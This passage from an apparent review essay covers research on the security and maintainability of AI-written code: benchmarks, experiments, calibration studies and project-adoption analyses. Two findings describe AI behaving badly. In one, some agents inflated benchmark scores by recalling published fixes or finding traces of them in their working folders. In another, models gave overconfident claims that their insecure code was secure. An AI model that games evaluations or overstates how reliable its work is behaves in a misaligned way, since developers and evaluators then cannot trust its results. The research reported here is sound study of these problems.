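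*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found a much smaller effect. An earlier test had found security weaknesses in 40% of GitHub Copilot's suggestions in situations where security mattered, but it had not compared them with code by human programmers. Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 people, nearly all computer science students, two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C. A random half saw suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. Automatic tools missed too many flaws and raised too many false alarms, so three of the researchers spent 66 person-hours reading all the code together, without knowing who had used AI.

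The researchers tested whether the AI group's rate of severe flaws per line was at most 10% higher than the other group's. For functions that compiled, the data supported this (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed their tests, the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), although the AI group's average rate was lower than the other group's.

Counting flaws per line makes longer programs look more secure, and the AI group wrote longer programs, averaging 281 lines against 248. In functions that passed the basic tests, the AI group had 2.24 severe flaws per function and the group without AI had 2.14. The difference is small by either measure, and the students wrote insecure C even without AI.

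The AI's suggestions were also about as faulty as the code students typed themselves. In the AI group, students typed 60% of the lines, and those lines contained 63% of the flaws.

### Why the results differ

The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Several of Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on one security decision, such as which encryption library to use, and an assistant could make that decision for someone who didn't know it mattered. The shopping-list task required careful memory handling throughout, which is easy to get wrong with or without help. Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm from AI in their only C task.

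The tools also worked differently. Perry and colleagues' participants asked questions in a separate window and could paste in a whole answer. The students writing the shopping list saw a few lines at a time, inside code they were already writing, and had two weeks to reconsider. Differences between the participants explain less, because both groups were mostly students. The two results may not conflict, since with samples this small, both are consistent with a moderate effect.

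Sandoval and colleagues asked participants only about their backgrounds in the exit questionnaire, so their experiment provides no evidence about overconfidence. Developers who use a coding agent in 2026 receive whole features, which is closer to pasting in complete answers than to accepting a few lines. Current tools also write far better code than Codex did in 2022, so neither experiment's percentages apply to them.

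### Scoring function and security on the same program

Security benchmarks leave out the human user and test what a model writes. Scoring security alone would be misleading, because a program that does nothing has no holes. Researchers therefore run two sets of tests on each program, one for function and one for security, and calculate

*insecure share of working programs = 1 − (share that work and are secure / share that work)*

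This is the figure that matters to a developer who has tried a feature, seen it work and is about to release it.

*BaxBench* (2025) asks models to write the server side of web applications. Its 392 tasks come from 28 application descriptions, each of which models must build in many different programming frameworks. After the functional tests, the benchmark attacks the running program with exploits written by experts. The best model in the 2025 results, OpenAI's o1, produced working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average across the models, the exploits succeeded against around half of the working programs.

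*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) repeated a small part of this test in October 2026, with three runs of 28 tasks each. Without a reminder about security, 73 programs worked, and the exploits failed against 51 of them, or 70%. With a reminder written to match the exploits, 67 programs worked, and the exploits failed against 58, or 87%. Few developers could write such a reminder, since they would need to know the attacks in advance. "Secure" here means only that no exploit succeeded. In one run, the benchmark produced no security result for 5 of the 28 programs, so at least 3 of the 17 counted as working and secure had not passed a full security test.

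### Rebuilding features that once had holes

Most developers add to existing software. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 186 tasks that involve adding a feature to an open-source Python project. They looked for changes in which developers had fixed a known security flaw and added tests for it. For each change, they took the version just before the fix, had an AI agent delete the affected feature, and had another agent write a request for that feature without mentioning the flaw.

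The coding agent being tested then writes the feature again. The project's older tests check whether the feature works, and the tests from the repair check whether the vulnerability has returned. Before using a task, the researchers confirmed that the version from before the repair passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and that the repaired version passed both. They also checked every security test by hand and rewrote those that would have rejected a different but equally safe solution. OpenAI found that many SWE-bench tests had a similar fault.

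In one task, the agent had to write Django's password-checking function. Claude 4 Sonnet's version accepted the right passwords and refused the wrong ones, but it responded faster for accounts without a usable password. An attacker could measure response times to find out which usernames exist. The safe version does extra work in those cases so that every response takes about the same time. A developer would not have noticed the difference by logging in normally.

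*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) reports scores for newer models from October 2026. The table shows its results for two of them, alongside results for the system that produced the most working solutions in Zhao and colleagues' tests. In each of the bottom two rows, the last figure can be calculated from the other two.

| Benchmark | Model | Work | Work and are secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
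|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79.3% |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 72% |

Claude Fable 5 wrote 450 solutions, of which 410 worked, but only 113 of the working ones were secure. A developer who assumed that every working solution was secure would have a calibration gap of +72 percentage points on these tasks. Both newer models used their highest reasoning setting, so a lack of thinking time is unlikely to explain the flaws. Both models now have successors, which may do better.

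The benchmarks contain different tasks, so the table doesn't measure progress from one model to the next. It does suggest that models have become much better at writing working features without a matching improvement in security. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern on their own tasks. Gemini 3 Pro produced about twice as many working solutions as Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same scaffold. But on tasks that all four tested models could solve, 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, averaged over three scaffolds.

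Endor Labs, which sells security tools, reports much the same pattern. On its *Agent Security League*, the code editor Cursor with GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% for function and 24.0% for security in April 2026. The company has an interest in alarming numbers, but it also found that some agents had scored too high because they remembered the projects' published repairs or found traces of them in their working folders (Compagna, 2026, *Recall, Not Reasoning*). After Endor Labs recalculated the scores, security remained far below function. Other benchmarks that use public repairs could have the same problem, which would make their security scores too high as well.

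These figures don't mean that 72% of AI-written features have security holes, because the researchers chose tasks where security matters, and Zhao and colleagues chose only features that people had already got wrong once. Many everyday requests, such as changing the colour of a button, give an attacker nothing to exploit. But Zhao and colleagues' tasks average 3.5 security tests each, all for known holes, so a solution can pass them and still contain a different hole.

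### Telling the agent to be careful

Zhao and colleagues had already given the agents in the results above a general reminder about security. They then tried two stronger ways of asking Claude 4 Sonnet for secure code. In one, the agent first chose the likely weaknesses from a list and then wrote the feature with those in mind. In the other, they told the agent which type of weakness the task would test for.

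| Instructions | Work | Work and are secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent chooses likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

Even when the agent was told the type of weakness, about 73% of the working solutions were insecure. Some solutions became secure, but others that had been working and secure stopped working, perhaps because the agent concentrated on security and neglected the feature. When the agent had to identify the weaknesses itself, it listed about seven per task and still often missed the relevant one.

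Reminders helped more in the rerun of *BaxBench*. The wording may explain this, since a reminder that matches the attacks gives the model more information than a category name does. Such advice is also probably easier to follow in a new program than in a project averaging more than 200,000 lines.

### Models' confidence in the security of their code

Insecure code would do less harm if the model that wrote it could warn the developer. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next write 36,000 solutions to 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. In a separate request, they asked each model for the probability that each of its solutions was secure.

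All three models were overconfident. By how much is less clear, because the paper contains two sets of figures for what appears to be the same measure:

| Model | Calibration gap, first set | Calibration gap, second set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | about +46 | about +40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | about +24 | about +7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | about +41 | about +20 |

The scoring also widened the gaps. The researchers asked how likely the code was to be secure, assuming it worked, but they counted all code that failed the functional tests as insecure. A model's 90% estimate for a secure but broken function therefore counted as badly overconfident. When the researchers left out code that didn't work, calibration improved.

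The models did much worse on 125 tasks from real projects in four programming languages, in which they had to repair a known security hole from a description of it. In 83% of its attempts, GPT-4o-mini was at least 80% confident in a repair that failed, compared with 17% on the small Python tasks. For the other two models, this share rose from about 10% to between 70% and 74%. Project size may not be the only reason. Repairing a known hole is a different job from writing a new function, and a repair also counted as a failure if the project no longer compiled.

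None of the three was among the strongest models of 2026. But Kaddour and colleagues found that newer agents are also overconfident about whether their code is correct, so developers have little reason to rely on an agent's assurance that its code is secure.

### Comparing AI-written code with human code

A 72% rate of insecurity among working solutions shows that AI is making software less safe only if people would have done better on the same tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, the human developers' first versions all worked and all contained a security flaw, so people would score 100% for function and 0% for security. Claude 4 Sonnet's 11.8% for security is higher, but the comparison is unfair to people because the researchers chose only tasks on which developers had made such a mistake.

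People also copied insecure code long before they had AI. Perry and colleagues cite a study of Android apps in which 15.4% contained code copied from Stack Overflow, and almost 98% of those apps had vulnerabilities.

A fairer comparison needs human and AI versions of the same code, chosen regardless of how secure the human version was. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected nearly 800,000 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from more than 34,000 open-source projects. They gave each function's written description to AI models from OpenAI's GPT family, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder, which wrote their own versions. The researchers then ran static analysis on the human and AI versions.

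In Python and Java, the AI-written functions had more security warnings than the human ones, and more severe ones. In C, human code had more high-severity warnings about memory safety. The two experiments from 2022 also found little or no harm from AI in C. Managing memory by hand gives people many chances to make mistakes, so AI-written C is compared with a weaker human baseline.

This comparison can't easily show whether people or models write safer code. The AI-written functions were about half as long as the human ones. In C, they may have had fewer dangerous lines simply because they did less, and static analysis can't show whether a shorter function does the same job. The human functions came from established projects, where other people may have reviewed and repaired them over the years. The models got at most a one-paragraph description and couldn't see the surrounding code. A coding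 agent that can read the whole project might do better.

Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from a set they had selected because it produced many warnings. About a third of its solutions received a security warning. The problem has not disappeared with newer models, but this result does not estimate how often their ordinary code is insecure. Counting warnings can also miss flaws such as the missing permission check in the invoice export.

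## Whether AI-written code is harder to change later

Unlike a wrong amount or a security hole, code that is hard to maintain does no damage until somebody has to change it.

Researchers can test how hard code is to change by giving it to another developer or agent with a new task. Otherwise, they have to wait for a real change or rely on a proxy, such as duplication or cyclomatic complexity, which takes seconds to compute but may not predict how hard the next change will be. An experiment that gave human developers such a task found no clear harm from AI. But agents that kept extending their own programs without supervision usually produced increasingly complicated code.

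### Handing the code to another developer

Of the 151 people who completed Borg and colleagues' experiment, 95% were professional developers. All 151 worked on RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,500 lines that the researchers call subpar.

In the first phase, developers added a new feature to the application, a recipe search that took time into account, and produced 76 working versions. They wrote 39 of these with AI, mostly late-2024 versions of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor, and 37 without it. In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of these versions at random and had to add cost to the search without using AI. Forty worked on AI-assisted code and 35 on code written without AI.

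| Result of the second phase | AI-assisted code | Code without AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) |
| Average CodeHealth score, 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median share of lines that tests run | 70% | 70% | 0 (−1 to +1 points) |
| Average self-rated productivity, 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) |

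None of these differences was statistically significant. The people who extended AI-assisted code had a shorter median completion time, but times varied so much within each group that the difference could easily be due to chance.

### How much the experiment could have missed

The experiment found no difference, but it can't rule one out. The interval for time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Compared with a median of 173 minutes, that ranges from about half the time to 22% more. A firm would care if every later change took a fifth longer.

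The main reason is that Borg and colleagues had 75 participants in the second phase instead of the 128 they had planned for. That gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one, by the usual statistical definitions of those sizes.

They also ran a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with an assumption about the likely effect. They estimated that code from habitual AI users took 12.6% less time to extend, with a plausible range from 45% less to 33% more. The probability that this code was faster to extend was 76%. It fell to just under 40% when they started from a pessimistic assumption about AI, so the data were too weak to settle the matter for somebody who began with doubts.

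The working times were imprecise because nearly half of the participants did not finish in one sitting and had to estimate their time to the nearest half hour. These estimates were probably about equally inaccurate in both groups, which would make a real difference harder to detect but would not create a false one.

The change was also small. The median developer in the second phase added 57 lines to AI-assisted code or 80 lines to code written without AI. One developer guessed that changing the code had taken less than five minutes of an hour and a half. Much of the rest of such a session is spent installing software and learning an unfamiliar project, which takes about as long whether or not AI helped write the last feature.

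In the first phase, the researchers let developers who preferred AI use it, and this group included more Java beginners. The 31% time saving in that phase therefore comes from comparing different kinds of developers as well as different ways of working. In the second phase, the researchers assigned the code to developers at random, but the people who had written it with AI still differed from those who had written it without. The researchers could adjust for this only by using self-reported skill and habits.

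Only versions that passed the researchers' acceptance tests went on to the second phase, so the experiment did not measure how much trouble a broken AI-written feature causes the next developer.

### What the CodeHealth score measures

CodeHealth is a commercial score from CodeScene, a code analysis company that employs Markus Borg, who led the study. A file scores 10 if it has none of the 25 or more code smells on CodeScene's list, and each smell lowers the score. The program's score is the average of its files' scores, with larger files counting for more. Earlier research by Borg and others linked low scores to higher maintenance costs and more defects.

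CodeScene designed the score for large systems, so the researchers made it more sensitive. For example, they counted a function as complex once its cyclomatic complexity reached 4 instead of 9.

The average covered the whole program, including some 2,500 lines that existed before the experiment, so adding 60 badly written lines would barely move it. We can therefore infer little about the new code from a difference of 0.05. This is a bigger problem than the involvement of a company that sells code analysis, since such a company arguably has more to gain from bad news about AI-written code than from a finding of no difference.

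In a count of individual code smells, 55% of the developers who extended AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse, compared with 31% of those who extended the other code. However, 20% of the AI-assisted group also removed a smell of this kind, compared with 9% of the other group. The AI-assisted code may have offered more opportunities both to worsen complex functions and to simplify them.

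A program can also get a high CodeHealth score after becoming much larger. One first-phase participant pushed the AI as far as possible and added 10,788 lines for a feature that most people wrote in a few hundred lines or fewer. About 90% of the additions were comments, tests and a large styling library, and the program got the second-highest CodeHealth score of the phase. Each file may have been easy to read, but anyone maintaining the program would have had far more files to look after.

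### Agents that extend their own programs

Bad design may not matter for a single small change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents over longer sequences of changes. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of a problem, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives new requirements and has to extend its own program, with no memory of the earlier conversation.

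In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At first the tool only has to find text in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches for code with a certain structure, the fourth adds automatic corrections, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that scatters rules about Python throughout its first version will have to rework them twice. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent makes all the design decisions and then has to build on them.

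Hidden tests check the program at each checkpoint. To pass under the strict score, it must satisfy every test for the new requirements and for all earlier checkpoints. In the original paper, GPT-5.5 did best, passing 29 of 196 checkpoints (14.8%). None of the 15 agents completed a whole problem without failing a test.

The strict score is harsh, because one unrepaired fault at the second checkpoint also fails the third, fourth and fifth. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only the tests for new requirements count, and 66.8% when only the tests of main functions mentioned or shown in the instructions count. So its programs usually did the main things they were supposed to do, as the invoice export did.

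### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the shape of the code at every checkpoint. Their first measure, structural erosion, is meant to capture a common habit of agents, which is to squeeze each new feature into a function that is already long and complicated. They give each function a mass:

*mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)*

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

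*erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions*

Take a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 100 | 16 × 10 = 160 |
| B | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| C | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |

Only A has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 160 / 200 = 80%.

Suppose someone rewrites A as four functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines. Each has a mass of 20 and none is above the limit, so erosion falls to zero however the code was divided. If each new function does one clear job, the program has probably become easier to change. But if the programmer simply cut A at every 25th line and the pieces all depend on each other's variables, the next developer has to read all four to understand any of them.

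Verbosity, the other measure, counts wasteful and repeated lines:

*verbosity = lines that are wasteful or duplicated / all lines*

The researchers wrote 137 rules to find wasteful lines, based partly on agents' code and partly on complaints from social media. Verbosity overlaps with the long-windedness that maintainers disliked in METR's study. It would also pick up the three copies of the invoice formatting code, which erosion would miss. If a program has a complex function elsewhere, extra copies of a simple function lower erosion slightly, because they add to the total mass.

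As agents extended their programs, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a main function that grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, while its complexity rose from 13 to 92. At first the function used a standard Python tool to read the options a user typed. By the end it read seven options by hand, each in two spellings. Simplified, one of them looked like this:

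```
elif word == "--role":
    role = words[i + 1]
    i += 2
elif word.startswith("--role="):
    role = word[len("--role="):]
    i += 1
```

The other six repeated the same pattern. One shared function could have handled them all. Instead, anyone who wants to change how options work has to edit fourteen branches.

The erosion score predicts little about an agent's next attempt, even though code like this looks hard to maintain. The score's correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint was practically zero (−0.018), while the correlation for the number of lines was −0.212. Length also predicted the cost of the next checkpoint much better than erosion did (0.502 against 0.167). Erosion may bother people more than agents, since a person can't take in a 240-line function at once, but the benchmark didn't test this because no human developers extended the programs.

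### Comparing agents' programs with human projects

A rising score is less worrying if human-written code gets worse at the same rate. Orlanski and colleagues therefore applied both measures to 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 past versions of each.

| | Agents' programs | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Growth in erosion per step | 2.6 points | 0.5 points |
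| Growth in verbosity per step | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The gap in average scores is large. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 GitHub stars had about the same erosion as projects with thousands. Most of the human code was written before agents existed, and in projects with enough versions from before and after January 2024, scores rose only slightly after that date.

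However, the two groups are hard to compare because the agents wrote new programs, while the human projects were ones that people had kept maintaining, and badly designed projects may be more likely to be abandoned early. The growth rates are even harder to compare because a step for an agent was a batch of new requirements, while a step for a human project was the interval between two sampled versions, which could contain one small fix or years of work.

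The agents also had little reason to write tidy code, because their instructions asked for a program that fully solved the specification and added, "That is all you need to do." Human developers who expect to maintain a project for years have more reason to keep its code tidy.

A high score doesn't always mean a project is in trouble, either. Hugging Face's transformers, a widely used machine-learning library, has a verbosity of 45%, slightly above the agents' average. It keeps a separate implementation for each family of models, which produces a lot of duplicated code. People can have good reasons for such a design, such as wanting to change one model without breaking the others.

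### Asking for cleaner code

If untidy code comes partly from the instructions, better instructions should help. The researchers used a longer prompt to ask three models for clean code and warn them against oversized functions, heavy nesting, unnecessary checks and other common faults. Each arrow in the table goes from the basic prompt to the longer one.

| Model | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict score |
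|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64% → 42% | 46% → 31% | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% → 28% | 33% → 24% | 10.7% → 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% → 21% | 32% → 21% | 14.8% → 9.2% |

Erosion fell by between 34% and 58% of its original value, and verbosity by between 28% and 36%. The reduction in the paper's abstract is "up to a third", which is about right for verbosity but too low for erosion. GPT-5.5's programs ended up with less erosion than the average human project.

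The cleaner code wasn't more correct. GPT-5.5's count of strictly solved checkpoints fell from 29 to 18, although part of that drop could be chance. Prompts that asked for quality, including one that told the agent to plan first, also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average. These prompts mostly lowered the starting level of erosion and verbosity without slowing their growth. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved between the first checkpoint and the last.

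The longer prompt also named many of the faults that the two measures count, so the lower scores show that the models followed the instructions. Someone would still have to change the programs to find out whether they had become easier to change.

### Scores for later models

*SlopCode Bench*, a results page from Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, lists scores for several models released since the paper. Each model ran with a setting for how much it should reason.

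| Model and reasoning setting | Strict score | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 49% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 70% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 47% |

GPT-6 Astra had the best strict score, passing 32 checkpoints (16.3%), three more than GPT-5.5. Both models with two entries had lower erosion with extra reasoning, but Claude Opus 5.5 solved slightly fewer checkpoints with it. The list does not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

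The strict score has hardly moved, which is odd given how much the same companies' models have improved on other coding benchmarks. Perhaps agents are still poor at anticipating cases that the instructions leave unstated, which many of the hidden tests check. Or some of the tests may be unfair. Because each checkpoint repeats the earlier tests, one unfair test at the start of a problem would make even a good model fail every later checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues reviewed each problem and revised ambiguous tests, but OpenAI had also screened SWE-bench Verified and later found serious faults in it.

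### Giving the same task to agents on different code

Orlanski and colleagues mention another benchmark, EvoClaw, which chains agents' work over 98 milestones. Pass rates on it fell from 80% to 38%. A drop like this doesn't prove that the agent's earlier code caused the failures, because the later tasks may be harder. To separate the two effects, researchers need to give an agent the same task twice, once on human code and once on AI-written code.

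In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent made the second and third changes in each sequence twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from its own earlier work. The researchers tested five coding systems, including Claude Code, with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the table, a change counts as solved if it passes its own hidden tests and those of all earlier changes.

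| State of the agent's earlier code | Pairs of attempts | Solved from developers' code | Solved from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Overall, agents did 14 percentage points worse on their own code than on the developers' code. The whole gap came from cases where the agents' code was already failing tests. When the agents' code passed all its tests, agents did about as well on it as on the developers' code. After the researchers removed tasks that the earlier work had already solved, the difference was 2.7 points in favour of the agents' code, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1.

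The 1.9% looks worse than it is, because an agent that inherits a hidden failure and isn't asked to repair it can solve its new task perfectly and still not count as successful. In 28% of the failing cases, the agent had not produced a valid change at the earlier step, which a developer would probably notice. On the new task alone, agents did 7.6 points worse when they inherited failures. One agent wrote faulty code for splitting a text into lines, then reused it for the next task and failed that too. The same agent solved the next task when it started from the developers' version.

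These results suggest that a developer's mistaken belief that a feature works can cause more trouble later than untidy code. If the invoice export mishandles commas and somebody builds a monthly report on it, the report will also be wrong, even if the agent wrote both neatly.

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, found that AI-written code was harder for an agent to build on than human code, even when it passed its tests. They took tasks from four benchmarks, deleted the code inside the functions involved, and had an agent rewrite it from a description. They kept only versions that passed all the existing tests without already solving the next task. An agent then attempted that task on both the rewritten code and the human original.

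Agents did worse on AI-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, which covered four models and four benchmarks. They did better in three and equally well in one. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Some of the comparisons are weak, since one benchmark had only 16 usable tasks. But across all the benchmarks, agents succeeded on only one of the two versions in 454 cases, and in 64% of those it was the human version. The models, which included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, date from 2025 or early 2026.

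Complexity, length and similar measures of the inherited code did not explain the difference. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code checks its inputs or handles errors. Suppose the human version of a function stops with an error if a customer number doesn't exist, while the agent's version returns an empty list of invoices. Both versions pass the tests if none of them tries a nonexistent number. A later feature that relies on the error to catch mistyped numbers will work with the human version but may send blank statements with the agent's.

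That kind of change accounts for only part of the gap. An AI judge linked it directly to the failed test in about a fifth of the cases it examined. The comparison also somewhat favours human code, because the project's developers wrote the later tests with their own code in mind. An agent's code could be just as easy to change and still fail those tests because it follows different conventions.

The two studies' results on working code may differ because Patel and colleagues' agents rewrote the same functions that the next task involved. In Pan and colleagues' sequences, 39% of the later changes were in files that no earlier change had touched, and the typical change was only 17 lines. Patel and colleagues found the smallest average drop, 4 points, on bug fixes and the largest, 8 points, on tasks that reorganise code. AI-written code may therefore be good enough to build on for small repairs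 but worse for deeper changes.

### One guided feature or many unguided ones

The findings from SlopCodeBench and from Borg and colleagues' experiment can both be correct because they concern different ways of working. Borg and colleagues' participants guided the AI through one feature, and only working code went on to the next developer. One participant with 30 years of experience described having to constantly remind the AI to follow current practice and pointing out poor code until it improved. In SlopCodeBench, nobody read the code between checkpoints or objected when the AI kept repeating the same pattern.

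The number of changes matters as well. Erosion in the agents' code rose by an average of 2.6 points per checkpoint. That rise would be almost impossible to notice after one extension in an experiment with 75 people whose times varied widely, but it adds up to about 18 points after seven.

The studies also measured different things. Borg and colleagues timed people at work, while erosion and verbosity are measures of the code itself. Connecting them would require another experiment, in which human developers take over programs that agents have repeatedly extended on their own. Patel and colleagues considered having people build on agents' code but decided that recruiting enough developers was impractical.

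For the firm with the invoice export, the difficulty of later changes therefore depends on how the code was produced. If the developer read the export code, had it tested properly and asked for one shared formatting function, the available evidence gives little reason to expect that AI's help will make the next change much harder. If she lets an agent add one feature after another and tests them only by clicking the buttons, she should expect more duplication and longer functions, and possibly some old faults carried into each new feature. Most companies probably work somewhere between these extremes, so whether their code becomes more complex depends on habits that neither study reproduced.

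## What happens to software projects after they adopt AI coding tools

In real projects, developers decide how much to use AI and how carefully to check its code. Open-source projects also keep a public record of every change, so researchers can compare a project's code before and after its developers adopted an AI tool. The hard part is estimating how the code would have changed without the tool.

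### The difference-in-differences method

Suppose that a group of projects starts using a coding agent in March and a similar group does not. A researcher counts the static-analysis warnings in every project in February and again in August, and gets these averages:

| | February | August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted the agent | 100 | 150 | +50 |
| Similar projects that did not | 90 | 110 | +20 |

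The adopting projects gained 50 warnings. But the others gained 20 over the same months without an agent, perhaps simply because they grew. The researcher therefore subtracts the second change from the first:

*estimated effect = (150 − 100) − (110 − 90) = 30 warnings*

Comparing the two groups in August alone would give 40, because the adopting projects already had 10 more warnings in February.

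The method assumes parallel trends, which here means that the adopting projects would also have gained 20 warnings if they had not adopted the agent. Nobody can directly observe whether this is true.

The assumption fails if a team adopts an agent because its project is about to change anyway. For example, a firm that plans to rebuild its billing website in the spring might buy an agent for the job. The rebuild would have brought new warnings even without the agent, but the calculation would include them in the agent's effect. The calculation can also understate the warnings an agent causes, for example if the team hires a strict new reviewer in the same month.

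Researchers usually check whether the two groups were already diverging in the months before adoption, which would make the assumption doubtful. Similar trends make it more plausible, but something else may still have changed in the month of adoption.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, applied this method to the code editor Cursor. They searched GitHub for the configuration files that give Cursor standing instructions about a project, and treated the date of the first such file as the adoption date. They found 806 projects with at least ten stars, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. For comparison, they picked 1,380 projects that showed no visible sign of adopting Cursor but had seemed about as likely to, judging by their age, popularity and recent activity. They followed both groups until August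 2025.

A configuration file shows that somebody set Cursor up, but not how many people used it or for how long. Some of the comparison projects may also have used Cursor without adding such a file. Both problems would tend to make Cursor's effect look smaller. Many comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the study estimates what Cursor added to the AI use that was already common. When the researchers kept only projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also made at least 80% of the commits (recorded changes), the rises in warnings and complexity were larger, as one would expect if Cursor had caused them.

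In the first month, adopting projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. This gain faded after two months. Warnings and complexity also rose and stayed higher for the six months after adoption that the researchers plotted. Complexity here means cognitive complexity, which is similar to cyclomatic complexity but gives extra weight to nested branches.

The table shows average changes over all months after adoption, estimated with two versions of difference-in-differences. An asterisk marks an estimate that could easily be due to chance.

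| | Main version | Alternative version |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3%* | −1%* |
| Lines added | +29% | +54% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | −10%* |
| Duplicated lines, as a share of all lines | +7%* | 0%* |
| Complexity | +42% | −4%* |

The alternative version estimates the effect separately for each group of projects that adopted at the same time, then averages the results. It also shows that adopters wrote more code, but it shows no decline in quality. He and colleagues suggest that it is imprecise because many of those groups are small, but that can't fully explain the difference. The 95% intervals for complexity, calculated from the reported standard errors, don't overlap: they run from +27% to +57% in the main version and from −23% to +20% in the alternative. Another difference is that only the main version adjusts for changes after adoption, such as growth in the project. The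 researchers can't say for certain which version is right about quality, and they advise caution with the quality findings.

### Worse code or more code

The warnings and complexity in this study are totals for a whole project, so they can rise just because the project has more code. The main analysis adjusts for the number of lines. But He and colleagues also fitted a second type of model, which accounts for how each month's figures depend on the previous month's, and in this model size explains much more of the rise. With size held constant in this model, they found no significant effect of Cursor on warnings and an increase of about 9% in complexity.

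Most of the extra warnings therefore seem to come from writing more code. A project that grew as fast without Cursor would probably have had about as many. This reflects better on Cursor than the 30% figure alone does, but maintainers still have to deal with all the extra warnings.

Many of the warnings are also minor. In a sample of warnings from the adopting projects, new warnings about naming conventions rose the most, from 12 to 33 per project per month. New warnings about logic errors rose from 7.6 to 9.7, and security warnings from 1.8 to 3.8. The researchers could not recover every warning and had no comparison group for these counts, so the counts are better evidence of the kinds of problem than of Cursor's effect.

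### Why the speed gain faded

The extra complexity may have slowed the projects down later. In the second model, doubling a project's complexity reduces the lines it adds the following month by 39%. (The paper gives 64.5%, but its estimate of −0.718 on a logarithmic scale implies 1 − 2^−0.718, or 39%.) But complexity rose by at most 42%, and it would have had to more than quadruple to cancel out Cursor's boost, so something else must have ended the gain.

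He and colleagues suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, ran into its limits and used it less. Projects whose developers were still editing their Cursor files did keep adding code faster. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conversation to Contribution*, found a similar decline in 1,240 open-source projects whose developers had saved their AI chats alongside the code. The share of commits linked to these chats fell from 33% in the first month after the first saved chat to 4% after a year. Some developers may have kept using AI but stopped saving their chats.

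If this explanation is right, developers who reported a burst of speed in their first weeks with Cursor may have been right. A survey taken in those weeks would not have covered what happened later.

### Projects that adopted agents

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) uses the same main method to study a wider range of coding agents, including Codex, Claude Code and Devin. It dates adoption from a project's first agent-written pull request and includes only projects with at least ten such pull requests. Most of these projects adopted agents in the spring and early summer of 2025.

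The study reports its results on a logarithmic scale, like many in this field. To turn an estimate into a percentage, one raises *e* (about 2.718) to that power and subtracts 1. The estimate for complexity in projects that had shown no earlier sign of AI was 0.299, so

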